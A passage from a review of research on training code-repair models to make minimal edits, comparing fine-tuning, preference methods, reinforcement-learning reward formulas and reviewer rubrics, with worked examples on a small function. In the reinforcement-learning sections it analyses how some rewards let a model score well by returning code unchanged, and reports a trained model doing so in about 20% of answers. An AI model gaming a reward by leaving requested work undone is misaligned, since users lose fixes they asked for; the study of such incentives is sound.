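Prompting helped much less than training. Asking the untrained DeepSeek-Coder to fix the Defects4J bugs "with the minimal change" raised its pass rate from 5.8% to 8.3%, but also slightly increased its average edit size, from 142.9 to 148.6 characters.

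### Which part of PAFT helps?

Yang and colleagues trained several versions of DeepSeek-Coder and tested them on Defects4J to separate the effects of PAFT's components. A higher code consistency rate means more lines match the buggy code.

| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Characters changed | Code consistency rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.1 | 93.5 | 70.6 |
| Also counting the prompt | 7.4 | 105.0 | 71.4 |
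| Also starting with small diffs | 8.3 | 111.2 | 68.3 |
| Also doubling the weight of copied tokens (full PAFT) | 10.1 | 80.7 | 76.3 |
| Weight of 4 for copied tokens | 8.2 | 106.9 | 77.8 |
| Weight of 0 for copied tokens | 7.3 | 120.2 | 75.8 |

Counting the prompt and starting with small diffs both raised the pass rate but made the edits larger. The order of the examples may have contributed to the larger edits, because each pass through the data ended with the largest diffs. Doubling the weight of copied tokens then reduced the average edit size by 27% and raised the pass rate again.

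However, the weighting did not make edits smaller by itself. In two versions that used it without counting the prompt, edits averaged 110.7 and 112.2 characters, larger than after ordinary fine-tuning. One possible reason is that the weighting also shifts the balance between prompt and answer. With a 100-token prompt, it would raise Patch A's share of the total loss from 21% to 34%. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

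The code consistency rate rose almost as much when copied tokens had no weight, which also casts some doubt on the idea that extra practice at copying explains the improvement. These models fixed at most about one bug in ten on a single attempt, and each average covers only the bugs that version fixed, so a few unusual patches could change the figures noticeably.

### Finding the bug before fixing it

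AdaPatcher, the system described in *Less is More* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses two models to repair a program. A locator marks the lines that need changing, and a modifier rewrites the program.

The researchers built their dataset from CodeNet, a collection of submissions to programming problems. Each example contains a failed Python program, a test that it failed, and a later program by the same person that passed. They kept only pairs with similar text, so the second program was likely to be a repair of the first. They report 52,168 examples, but their training, validation and test sets add up to 52,618. The passing program isn't necessarily a minimal repair, because its author may also have tidied the code between submissions.

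To train the locator, Dai and colleagues ran each buggy program on the test it had failed. They recorded the order in which its lines ran and how the variables changed, then added this record to the code as comments. The locator learned to reproduce the program with a minus sign before each faulty line. For `pair_sums`, the input would show that `[1, 2, 3]` gave `[3]` when the test expected `[3, 5]`, and the locator should mark the `return` line.

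The modifier learned to write the fixed program from this marked version. Because the locator makes mistakes, the researchers also trained the modifier on some of the locator's predictions. This taught the modifier not to change a line just because it was marked.

The last step used preference pairs and a variant of DPO called DPO-Positive. Its loss is:

```
loss = -log sigmoid(r(better) - r(worse) - g)

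r(answer) = 0.1 * log(P_new(answer) / P_old(answer))
g         = 5 * max(0, log(P_old(better) / P_new(better)))
```

`P_old` is the probability of an answer before this step, and `P_new` is its probability under the model being trained. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Without `g`, this is the ordinary DPO loss, which depends only on the gap between the two answers. Training can therefore reduce the loss while making both answers less likely.

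Suppose training halves the probability of Patch A, the better answer, and cuts Patch B's to a tenth. The DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62, even though the model is less likely to write Patch A. With `g`, the loss rises to 3.34, so training pushes Patch A's probability back up.

### How much did the preference pairs add?

Dai and colleagues tested AdaPatcher on 1,668 programs. The table gives their results as percentages. "Lines kept" is their measure of how much of the original code remains, and the last column shows how often a repair broke a test that had passed.

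| Model that writes the repair | Method | Correct | Lines kept | Broke a passing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.12 | 51.16 | 14.21 |
| CodeLlama 7B | AdaPatcher without preference pairs | 32.07 | 56.78 | 16.73 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Full AdaPatcher | 31.95 | 57.18 | 16.97 |
| GPT-4o | Prompt only | 62.77 | 27.40 | 34.65 |
| GPT-4o | Prompt and trained locator | 67.57 | 48.69 | 12.83 |
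| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompt only | 53.59 | 34.05 | 24.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompt and trained locator | 53.24 | 61.23 | 26.56 |

Most of CodeLlama's improvement came before the preference step. Training on the preference pairs then raised the share of lines kept by 0.4 points and lowered accuracy by 0.12 points, or about two programs out of 1,668. The gain was larger on programs longer than 20 lines, where the share rose from 44.43% to 46.32%. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that preference training affects correctness and leave the problem to future work.

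The locator looks more useful. Even without further training, GPT-4o and Claude kept far more of the original code when the prompt included the locator's marks. GPT-4o's gain in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the researchers gave commercial models no credit for some correct answers that ignored the instruction to repair the existing code.

Yang and colleagues also compared AdaPatcher with their own method, PAFT, using DeepSeek-Coder on Defects4J. AdaPatcher had a lower pass rate (5.9% against 10.1%) and made larger edits on average (112.4 characters against 80.7), but its code consistency rate was slightly higher (79.3% against 76.3%). Because they compared whole systems, the results don't show whether examples work better than preference pairs.

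### What a preference pair can teach

The design of the preference pairs may limit what AdaPatcher's modifier can learn from them. Dai and colleagues describe the better answer as correct with fewer modifications, and the worse answer as incorrect with more. Because the better answer is both correct and less modified, a model could rank every such pair correctly by learning only to prefer working code or only to prefer smaller edits.

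A pair for `pair_sums` has this problem if the better answer is Patch A and the worse one adds Patch B's conversion line but leaves the wrong number in place. The worse answer is both larger and incorrect. A cleaner pair uses Patches A and B themselves:

```
Prompt:  Fix pair_sums so that pair_sums([1, 2, 3]) == [3, 5].

Better:  return [xs[i] + xs[i+1] for i in range(len(xs) - 1)]

Worse:   xs = [float(x) for x in xs if x is not None]
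         return [xs[i] + xs[i+1] for i in range(len(xs) - 1)]
```

Both answers contain the fix and pass the test, so correctness on the test can't explain the label. But Patch B is also the longer answer, and it changes what the function does with missing values. From this pair alone, a model could learn to write shorter code or to avoid input checks. Other pairs can help separate these lessons:

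| Better answer | Worse answer | What the pair adds |
|---|---|---|
| Patch A | The rewrite that uses `zip` | The smaller edit is better even though the resulting code is longer |
| Patch A | The unchanged function | The larger edit is better because the smaller one doesn't fix the bug |

Confusing edit size with answer length could even encourage rewrites. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) includes 3,349 pairs for "conciseness", each made from the shortest and longest solutions to a programming problem. By that standard, the `zip` rewrite (21 tokens) is better than Patch A (26 tokens).

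Zhu and colleagues use pairs in which both answers pass the tests, so edit size isn't confounded with correctness. In a version of their experiment with one planted bug per program, DPO training on such pairs cut the average excess edit distance from 0.089 to 0.013, but the pass rate also fell from 74.5% to 64.0%. This may be because no pair shows a failed repair as the worse answer, so the model learns to prefer smaller edits without learning that an edit can be too small to fix the bug.

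They also trained a model with DPO-Positive on the same kind of pairs, which tests AdaPatcher's loss separately from its choice of pairs. On unfamiliar types of bug, this model passed 71.8% of tasks with an average excess of 0.064, while the DPO model passed 78.7% with an average excess of 0.092. So the extra term in DPO-Positive did not preserve correctness in this test.

Weak tests can also produce mislabeled pairs. The wrong patch for `pair_sums`, whose loop always runs twice, passes the only test and makes a smaller edit than Patch B. If these two patches were a model's only passing attempts, Zhu and colleagues' rule would label the wrong one as better.

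### Pairs from developers' decisions

Researchers could also build preference pairs from the edits that developers accept and reject. These decisions reflect real needs, but developers accept or reject edits for many reasons besides size.

Commits, the sets of changes that programmers save together, offer examples of accepted edits. However, *Next Edit Prediction* (2025) notes that many commits combine unrelated edits, such as correcting a typo and refactoring a function. To build its dataset, the paper used a model to check whether the last edit in each sequence followed logically from the earlier ones. That check gives some information about whether an edit belongs to the same task, but the dataset includes only commits that add code without deleting any, so it would exclude a one-word replacement like the fix for Cli-28.

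About one in six suggested edits to posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, is rejected, according to *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026). Rejected edits tend to make larger changes, but the difference is small. The contributor's record is a stronger signal of whether an edit will be accepted. People whose edits were accepted had an average of 52 earlier accepted edits, compared with 29 for those whose edits were rejected. A model trained on these decisions might therefore learn the habits of experienced contributors, which may or may not include keeping edits small.

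The DECODE dataset records what developers do after accepting code from an AI assistant. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) collected 53,614 before-and-after pairs from 1,141 developers. The dataset contains no suggestions that developers rejected outright, but they abandoned 31% of the accepted completions within 15 minutes.

Treating the developer's version as better and the AI's as worse would give a mixed signal about scope. When a model classified the edits, 56% changed what the code did, 14% improved its quality, 10% customized details such as names and values, and 9% removed the AI's code. A developer who deletes Patch B's conversion line may be rejecting an unrequested change, but one who adds a feature may be moving on to the next task. Even a deletion is ambiguous, because the code could have been wrong, unnecessary or no longer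 wanted.

EDIT-Bench comes closer to a direct comparison. A developer highlights some code, writes an instruction and chooses between edits by two models. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 500 of these choices. It uses a model to score the edits on qualities such as clarity and error handling, then estimates how much each quality influenced the developers' choices.

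Developers valued clear, explicit code, and Mittal and colleagues suggest that they see an edit as a chance to improve the code. In one example, the developer chose the version with more comments but less error handling. Programmers also disagreed about which version was better. When others rejudged 30 examples, the majority agreed with the original developer only two-thirds of the time. Training on these choices could teach a model to write clearer code, but it could also reward changes that go beyond the request.

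## What happens when reinforcement learning penalises large edits?

Small models make much smaller edits after training with an edit penalty, and they usually fix about as many bugs as before, or more. But a penalty can encourage a model to leave code alone when it should change it. The strength of that incentive depends on the reward formula, because some formulas give a large working repair a lower score than no repair.

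Unlike the offline methods in the previous section, reinforcement learning has the model make new attempts throughout training. The reward therefore applies to the kinds of edit the model currently makes. Rewarding correctness alone can make those edits larger, so the rewards described here also depend on their size.

### Subtracting the excess

Zhu and colleagues use the simplest design:

```
reward = 0.1 - e    if the repair passes the tests
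reward = -0.2       if it fails or isn't valid code
```

Here `e` is the excess edit distance, which is 0 when a repair is the same size as the minimal one. A passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than a failed repair.

For `pair_sums`, Patch A has no excess and scores 0.10. Patch B has an excess of 0.380, so it scores −0.28. A no-op, which returns the code unchanged, fails the test and scores −0.20. The `pair_sums` scores in this section are original calculations from the papers' formulas.

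Suppose a model makes four attempts: Patch A, Patch B and two patches that fail. The average reward is −0.145. Patch A scores 0.245 above it, the failed patches 0.055 below it, and Patch B 0.135 below it. Training therefore discourages Patch B more than the patches that don't fix the bug. If Patch B were the only passing attempt, the failed patches would score slightly above average, and training would reinforce them.

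The penalty is this harsh partly because `pair_sums` is so short. In its 26-token body, 12 unneeded tokens are enough to make a one-token fix score lower than a failure. In a 110-token function, it would take 48.

### Penalizing only correct answers

Ke and colleagues call their method edit-aware GRPO, or EA-GRPO. It never scores a correct repair below an incorrect one:

```
reward = 1 - beta * sigmoid((cost - mean) / sd)    if correct
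reward = 0                                         if incorrect
```

The cost is the line-based edit cost from fix_p@k. The mean and standard deviation (`sd`) come from the correct answers in the same group, so the penalty depends on how an edit compares with the model's other working repairs. The formula doesn't need a reference repair.

The penalty applies only if the share of correct answers in the group reaches a threshold, `alpha`. Below that, every correct answer scores 1. The threshold is meant to let the model learn to fix bugs before it learns to keep its edits small. In the main experiments, `alpha` is 0.8 and `beta` is 0.05.

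A group with one Patch A, one Patch B and one no-op would be only two-thirds correct, which is too low to turn the penalty on, so both patches would score 1. Ke and colleagues sample eight attempts per bug. If the model writes Patch A four times, Patch B three times and a no-op once, seven of the eight are correct and the penalty applies. Patch A then scores about 0.99, Patch B about 0.96 and the no-op 0.

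This version of GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of the group's scores, so even a gap of 0.03 or less can have a large effect when the scores are otherwise equal. In the group above, the no-op accounts for nearly all the spread, and training reinforces Patch A only slightly more than Patch B (0.41 against 0.34). If all eight attempts pass, four with each patch, the scores differ only because of edit size, and Patch A's value becomes about +1 and Patch B's about −1. The penalty therefore has its greatest effect on bugs that the model already fixes reliably.

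### Multiplying correctness by size

Zhong and colleagues use GRPO in CROCODIL, their method for training models to edit code written by other models. Its reward is a product:

```
reward     = similarity * execution

similarity = 1 / (1 + 0.33 * D_model / D_developer)
D          = (characters changed + 1) * (lines changed + 1)

execution  = 0.2 * builds + 0.4 * old_tests + 0.4 * new_tests
```

`D` is the size of an edit. The similarity term compares the size of the model's edit with that of the developer's edit to the same function, so a task that needed a large change allows a larger edit. In the execution term, `builds` is 1 if the edited code compiles and 0 if it doesn't. `old_tests` is the pass rate on tests that the original code passes, and `new_tests` is the pass rate on tests that it fails.

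To score `pair_sums`, suppose Patch A is the developer's edit and the project has a second test, which checks that an empty list gives an empty list. The faulty function already passes that test.

- **Patch A** changes one character on one line, so its magnitude is 2 × 2 = 4. Its similarity is 1/1.33, or 0.75. It passes everything, so its reward is also 0.75.
- **Patch B** changes 46 characters and two lines, so its magnitude is 47 × 3 = 141, about 35 times the developer's. It passes everything too, but its reward is only 0.08.
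- **The no-op** has a magnitude of 1 and a similarity of 0.92. It runs and passes the old test but not the new one, so its execution score is 0.6 and its reward is 0.55.

The same formula shows when a correct edit scores below a no-op. If the developer's edit is long, a no-op's similarity is close to 1, so its reward is about 0.6. A fully correct edit scores less than that when:

```
1 / (1 + 0.33 * D_model / D_developer) < 0.6

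D_model / D_developer > 2.02
```

For `pair_sums`, the limit is about 2.4 instead, because a no-op's similarity is further from 1 when the developer's edit is tiny. A model reaches twice the developer's magnitude by changing only about 40% more characters and 40% more lines, because magnitude multiplies the two.

This calculation assumes that the unchanged function still builds, but it often doesn't, probably because the rest of the pull request has changed something it depends on, such as the name of a type. When the trained model returned the code unchanged on evaluation tasks, that code built only 19% to 37% of the time, depending on which model had written it. Unchanged code that doesn't build can't pass any tests, so returning it gets no reward.

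### When does doing nothing pay?

All three rewards put Patch A first, but they disagree about whether Patch B is better than no change at all:

| Answer to `pair_sums` | Zhu and colleagues | EA-GRPO | CROCODIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Patch B | −0.28 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| No-op | −0.20 | 0 | 0.55 |

Only EA-GRPO ranks Patch B above the no-op, which leaves the person who asked for the fix with a broken function. There is still an argument for the opposite order, because a failing test makes an unfixed bug obvious, while Patch B's unrequested conversion passes unnoticed.

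The rewards also create different incentives for a model that is unsure of the fix. Zhu and colleagues' reward and EA-GRPO give unchanged code the same score as any other failure, so the model loses nothing by trying a small edit. CROCODIL gives partial credit to code that builds and keeps passing the old tests, so a model can earn all of that credit by leaving the function unchanged, without risking a broken build or a failed test.

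If a model's failed attempts at Patch A didn't run at all, then under CROCODIL, trying would earn more reward on average than a no-op only if the model succeeded more than 74% of the time (0.55 divided by 0.75). The real threshold is lower because some failed attempts earn partial credit and some no-ops earn none. Even so, the risk of earning less is a plausible reason for a weak model to leave difficult code alone.

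### A capped penalty for whole projects

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BOOSTAPR*, include a size penalty in a system that repairs whole projects. For each patch, they calculate:

```
score = w1 * applies + w2 * tests_passed - g * min(h * size, cap)
```

`applies` is 1 if the patch fits the existing files and 0 otherwise, and `tests_passed` is the share of tests that pass. The other letters are fixed weights. The penalty rises in proportion to the size of the patch up to the cap, beyond which extra lines add no further penalty. The cap prevents one enormous patch from receiving an extreme score. Like CROCODIL's similarity term, this penalty also applies to patches that fail tests.

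A second model learns to predict this score from the patch alone, without access to the bug, and its predictions, rather than the score itself, serve as the repair model's reward. Li and colleagues found that hiding the bug from the second model led to a higher pass rate (40.7%, against 38.9% with the full context). But without the bug, that model has little basis for distinguishing a fix that has to be long from a short one with unneeded additions.

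A third model divides the reward among the edited parts of the patch. Its training treats every edited part of a passing patch as a good example, so Patch B's conversion line would count as good along with the correction.

Training raised the pass rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench Verified from 17.8% to 40.7%. Supervised fine-tuning added 5.6 points, reinforcement learning with the predicted score added 14.9, and dividing credit among edits added 2.4. These comparisons don't measure patch size, so they don't show whether the penalty made patches smaller.

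### Size or resemblance to the developer's patch?

A reward could instead measure how closely the model's patch resembles the developer's. CROCODIL's similarity term uses only the size of the developer's edit, so a model can make a different edit of the same size without losing any reward.

Li and colleagues tested a reward based on BLEU, which measures how closely two texts resemble each other by counting the short sequences of words or symbols they share. The table shows pass rates as percentages. All four versions started from the same model and used the same training data.

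| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to the developer's patch | 35.6 | 13.8 |
| Resemblance, with credit divided among edits | 36.8 | 15.1 |
| Predicted score based on running the code | 38.3 | 19.2 |
| Predicted score, with credit divided among edits | 40.7 | 24.8 |

The resemblance reward did worse in both pairs, especially on Defects4J, whose Java bugs were unlike the Python training data. One reason is that many bugs have several good fixes. Of the system's correct SWE-bench patches, 41% shared less than half their tokens with the developer's patch.

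A measure of resemblance can also favor a wrong answer. If a model changed the 2 in `pair_sums` to a 3, the function would match Patch A in 25 of its 26 tokens and still be broken. The correct rewrite using `zip` would match far fewer. This experiment used only one measure, so another might do better, but it would still have to account for valid fixes that look different.

### Four training methods on unfamiliar bugs

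The clearest comparison of reinforcement learning with other methods comes from Zhu and colleagues, who trained the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in four ways. The training set contained 4,141 programs, each with one to ten planted bugs. The four methods were:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT):** The model learned to reproduce the exact reversal of each planted bug.
- **Rejection-sampled SFT:** The model wrote eight repairs for each program, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the three smallest edits that passed.
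- **DPO:** The model learned to prefer the smallest passing edit to the largest.
- **Reinforcement learning:** The model made 16 attempts at each program and received the subtracted-penalty reward.

The researchers then tested each version on 400 programs with the 14 familiar types of bug and on programs with 20 unfamiliar types, such as swapping `any` with `all`. They also used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, to check whether training had made the model worse at coding in general. The untrained model scored 32.6% on LiveCodeBench.

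| Training method | Pass@1, familiar bugs | Excess, familiar bugs | Pass@1, unfamiliar bugs | Excess, unfamiliar bugs | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.932 | 0.002 | 0.458 | −0.008 | 17.7 |
| Rejection-sampled SFT | 0.782 | 0.100 | 0.780 | 0.107 | 25.7 |
| DPO | 0.752 | 0.021 | 0.787 | 0.092 | 28.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.802 | 0.046 | 0.782 | 0.050 | 33.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced the best result on familiar bugs and the worst on unfamiliar ones. The model seems to have learned to reverse 14 specific kinds of bug, which is less useful than learning to make small repairs. It also lost nearly half its score on LiveCodeBench.

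The other three methods passed about the same share of unfamiliar tasks, with DPO ahead of reinforcement learning by only two tasks out of 400. They differed more in edit size. DPO's average excess rose from 0.021 on familiar bugs to 0.092 on unfamiliar ones, while reinforcement learning's barely changed. Reinforcement learning was also the only method that did not lower the LiveCodeBench score, although its gain of 0.6 points is too small to count as an improvement.

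This table omits the untrained model's repairs, but Zhu and colleagues included them when they repeated the comparison with exactly one bug in every program. Reinforcement learning cut the untrained model's excess from 0.089 to 0.024 and left the pass rate almost unchanged, at 75.3%. Rejection-sampled SFT reached 75.8% with an excess of 0.061. DPO made even smaller edits but lowered the pass rate by more than ten points.

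Reinforcement learning might have had an advantage because it used 16 attempts per program instead of eight. With eight attempts, the model passed 76.3% of the unfamiliar tasks with an excess of 0.030. With four, it passed 75.5% with an excess of 0.046. Using fewer attempts lowered the pass rate by two or three points, but the edits stayed small. The remaining difference probably comes from the training method, which in reinforcement learning includes scoring new attempts as the model changes.

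### Which parts of the reward matter?

Zhu and colleagues also trained the model with parts of the reward removed or added, again testing it on unfamiliar bugs:

| Reward | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.735 | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 0.775 | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and cognitive complexity | 0.770 | 0.151 | 0.769 |
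| Correctness and edit size (full reward) | 0.782 | 0.050 | 0.185 |

Adding a penalty for cognitive complexity made the model's code more complex. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the measure is too coarse for small repairs. Most one-token fixes don't change a function's branches or loops, so the complexity score often can't distinguish a careful repair from an unnecessary rewrite.

More surprisingly, rewarding edit size alone led to a higher pass rate than rewarding correctness alone. The researchers attribute this mainly to how they built the data. They planted every bug by making small changes to a working program, so a correct repair close to the original always exists. Among a model's attempts, small edits are more likely to be the exact correction and large ones to be rewrites with new mistakes, so edit size gives some information about correctness.

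But edit size can't be the whole explanation, because a model can minimize it by changing nothing. If the reward were just −`e`, a no-op on `pair_sums` would score 0.038 and Patch A would score 0, so a model that maximized this reward would never fix anything. Zhu and colleagues don't say whether failed repairs still received −0.2 in this experiment. If they did, the "edit size only" reward also penalized failure and differed from the full reward only in lacking the 0.1 bonus for passing, which would explain why the two models performed so similarly.

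The result depends on using tasks that need only small edits. If a request needed 40 new lines, the smallest attempts would usually be incomplete, and a reward for small edits would favour them.

### Does the habit need a large change to the model?

Full training adjusts all of a model's internal numbers. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves them fixed and trains a small set of additional numbers, called an adapter. The adapter's rank determines its size. Zhu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with adapters of different ranks and tested them on unfamiliar bugs:

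| Adapter rank | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance | Change on LiveCodeBench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.738 | 0.166 | −2.2 |
| 8 | 0.775 | 0.112 | −2.2 |
| 16 | 0.805 | 0.087 | −0.5 |
| 32 | 0.795 | 0.065 | −1.1 |
| 64 | 0.797 | 0.051 | +0.1 |
| Full training | 0.782 | 0.050 | +0.6 |

The rank-64 adapter nearly matched full training on edit size and had a slightly higher pass rate. Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is mostly a style preference, not a new coding skill. This fits the results, since pass rates stop improving at rank 16 while edits keep getting smaller at higher ranks. A developer can also load the adapter for repairs and remove it for other work.

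The method also worked on larger Qwen3 models, up to 14 billion parameters. Their edits became steadily smaller during training, and their pass rates stayed the same or improved.

The next table compares two of the models before and after training, using the single-method Java bugs described earlier:

| Model | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Excess before | Excess after | Tokens changed before | Tokens changed after |
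|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 7.4% | 7.0% | 0.114 | 0.060 | 51.9 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 14.9% | 14.5% | 0.105 | 0.074 | 40.3 | 34.5 |

Both models made smaller edits in a language and on a kind of bug that they had not trained on, but neither fixed more bugs.

### How much does EA-GRPO help?

Ke and colleagues trained their models on bugs the models had created. For each correct program, the model wrote 32 broken versions. The researchers kept the four that differed most from one another, then removed any that still passed the tests. This produced 10,242 Python examples and 11,200 Verilog examples without manual labeling.

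The table shows the results as percentages. As before, the minimal share is fix_1@1 divided by pass@1.

| Model and language | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Fix_1@1 before | Fix_1@1 after | Minimal share before | Minimal share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Verilog | 57.36 | 68.66 | 36.70 | 68.11 | 64 | 99 |
| 7B, Python | 86.28 | 91.19 | 60.67 | 81.62 | 70 | 90 |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.91 | 52.64 | 34.08 | 37.40 | 74 | 71 |
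| 3B, Python | 53.78 | 79.05 | 33.72 | 67.96 | 63 | 86 |

The 7B model improved on both measures in both languages, and nearly all of its correct Verilog repairs became minimal. The 3B model fixed more Verilog bugs, but a slightly smaller share of its correct repairs were minimal. The accuracy threshold may explain this. The penalty applies only when the model passes at least 80% of its attempts at a bug, and a model that passes only about half its attempts overall will often fall short. The penalty still seems to have had some effect, because when the same model was trained for correctness alone, only 39% of its correct repairs were minimal.

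Training also narrowed the range of Python bugs the 3B model could fix. With ten attempts per task, the untrained model solved 86.5% of tasks and the EA-GRPO model solved 81.1%. A user who generates many answers and keeps one that passes might do better with the untrained model, though its repairs would usually be larger.

Smaller edits can also make a model faster. Some systems use the original code as a guess at the model's next tokens, and the model checks several of them at once. The more code the model keeps, the more guesses are right. With this technique, EA-GRPO raised the 7B model's speed on Verilog from 24.3 to 28.2 tokens per second, while training for correctness alone lowered it to 15.9.

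### The threshold and the weight

Ke and colleagues tested several settings of EA-GRPO on the 7B model's Python repairs:

| Threshold (`alpha`) | Penalty weight (`beta`) | Pass@1 (%) | Fix_1@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (penalty always on) | 0.05 | 90.73 | 81.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 85.06 | 80.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 91.19 | 81.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 88.78 | 77.93 |
| 1.1 (penalty always off) | none | 89.82 | 47.44 |

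Ke and colleagues argue that a low threshold makes the model neglect correctness. Their results give little support for this at the smaller weight, where removing the threshold changed both scores by less than half a point. The second row has a much lower pass rate, but it differs from the others in both threshold and weight. The untrained model already passed 86% of these tasks, so the threshold might matter more on harder ones.

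A stronger penalty on large edits produced fewer minimal repairs. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.05 to 0.25 at the same threshold lowered the pass rate by 2.4 points and fix_1@1 by 3.7 points.

The formula suggests a possible reason. With a weight of 0.05, every correct answer scores at least 0.95. If one of the eight attempts fails, the average can't exceed 0.875, so training reinforces every correct answer. With a weight of 0.25, a correct answer can fall to nearly 0.75. In a group with six copies of Patch A, one Patch B and one failure, Patch B's score would be just below the average, so training would slightly discourage a working repair even though the model still sometimes fails to fix the bug.

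### CROCODIL's smaller edits

Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B, the model that made the largest edits in their study of Rust code. They used only 355 editing tasks, all on functions written by Qwen3.5 35B, and trained an adapter instead of the whole model. They then tested it on functions written by five models, in projects outside the training data.

The table covers four of those five authors. Edit size is the average number of characters changed, and the last two columns include only tasks that Olmo3 7B solved both before and after training.

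| Author of the code | Edit size before, all tasks | Edit size after, all tasks | Edit size before, solved both times | Edit size after, solved both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 413 | 233 | 93 | 74 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 414 | 201 | 157 | 106 |
| Olmo3 7B | 291 | 166 | 106 | 58 |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 376 | 221 | 94 | 96 |

Across all tasks, edits shrank by an average of 41% to 51%, but these averages include failed edits and answers that changed nothing. On tasks solved both times, edits shrank by 20% for code written by Qwen3.5 and 33% for code written by GPT-OSS, but did not shrink for code written by Olmo3.1 32B. The figures for Olmo3 7B's own code cover ten or fewer tasks. Unneeded changes therefore fell for some models' code, but by considerably less than the overall averages.

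Training raised the share of edits that passed every test on code by four of the five authors. The largest gain was on code by Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, from 12.4% to 20.9%. The share fell only on Olmo3 7B's own code, from 24.1% to 20.3%, a difference of three tasks out of 79.

Some of the new successes came from making only the requested change. In one task, a function called `endianness` needed one new case for another type of processor. The trained model added only that case. The untrained model also invented a definition of processor types, which contained invalid syntax and stopped the program from building.

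### Unchanged code and missed renames

After CROCODIL training, Olmo3 7B returned the code unchanged in 19.94% of its answers. All of these answers failed, because Zhong and colleagues had removed any task where the existing code passed the tests. They interpret this as caution, with the model leaving the code alone when it can't make the edit correctly. They don't report how often the model did this before training, so it isn't clear how much of the 19.94% is due to the penalty.

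For a user, an unchanged function may be better than a broken one, provided the model reports that it made no change. But returning functions unchanged distorts measures of edit size, since each one counts as an edit of zero characters. It could also raise the share of answers that build, so Zhong and colleagues checked the tasks where the trained model changed something. On those tasks, its answers still built more often than the untrained model's for every author except Olmo3 7B itself, where the two tied.

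The trained model also missed small changes that the request required, especially renames. In one task, a pull request renamed an error type from `LexError` to `Reject`, and the function `cooked_byte_string` had to use the new name. The untrained model made the replacement, but the trained model kept the old name and introduced a syntax error in an unrelated line.

The reward did not favour this answer, because an edit that doesn't build receives no reward. The model may have learned to tend to avoid changing existing names, which helps when a rename is unnecessary but hurts when the request depends on one. Training on more tasks that require renames might teach it when to make them, but Zhong and colleagues did not test this.

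## How do reviewers and model judges grade the scope of a patch?

The rewards in the previous section measure the size of an edit, but a programmer reviewing a patch judges whether each change belongs in it. A model can attempt the same judgment with a rubric, a written list of criteria. Rubrics help select working patches, but none of the studies discussed here compares rubric-based scope grades with programmers' judgments. Valid fixes also tend to lose points when they differ from the fix the rubric was written for.

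### What maintainers reject

Maintainers are the programmers who decide which patches a project accepts. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines how often they would accept patches that pass a benchmark's tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 patches written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, for issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them who had written each patch.

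The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so METR reports the models' results relative to that figure. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers still would not merge about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments.

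For each rejection, the maintainer chose a main reason:

- **Core functionality:** The patch doesn't resolve the issue or has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** The patch touches unrelated code and causes something to fail.
- **Code quality:** The code is verbose, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

METR's study has no separate category for excess changes. An unneeded line would count as a breakage if it caused a failure and as poor quality if it was only clutter, so we can't tell from the study how many patches the maintainers rejected for over-editing. METR also removed leftover debugging files before the review, so the maintainers never saw one common kind of excess.

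GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. It also had the largest excess of the 13 models in the earlier table from Zhu and colleagues. Unneeded code may therefore have contributed to the rejections, but poor style could also explain them.

### Reviewers need a shared rule

Experts often disagree about scope when each applies a personal standard. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had three members of their own team judge 52 patches for five bugs at Google. All the patches made a failing test pass. Each rater first wrote a list of requirements for a valid fix, then marked every patch as valid or invalid.

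The raters' agreement was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.31). One main reason was that they disagreed about whether unnecessary changes were acceptable. They also interpreted the causes of the bugs differently and misunderstood some of the code.

The raters then discussed their disagreements and wrote a shared rubric for each bug. Three new people used these rubrics on the same patches and reached a kappa of 0.66. When the same person judged the patches with two different rubrics, the two sets of verdicts agreed only moderately, with kappas from 0.35 to 0.49.

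If a rubric doesn't mention unneeded changes, each grader has to decide whether those changes matter. A shared rule makes the grades more consistent, though the rule can still be bad.

### Turning scope into criteria

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, have a model write the rubric. An agent reads the issue, explores the project's code, and writes criteria in four areas:

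- **File change:** The edits are small, in the right place, and sufficient for the fix.
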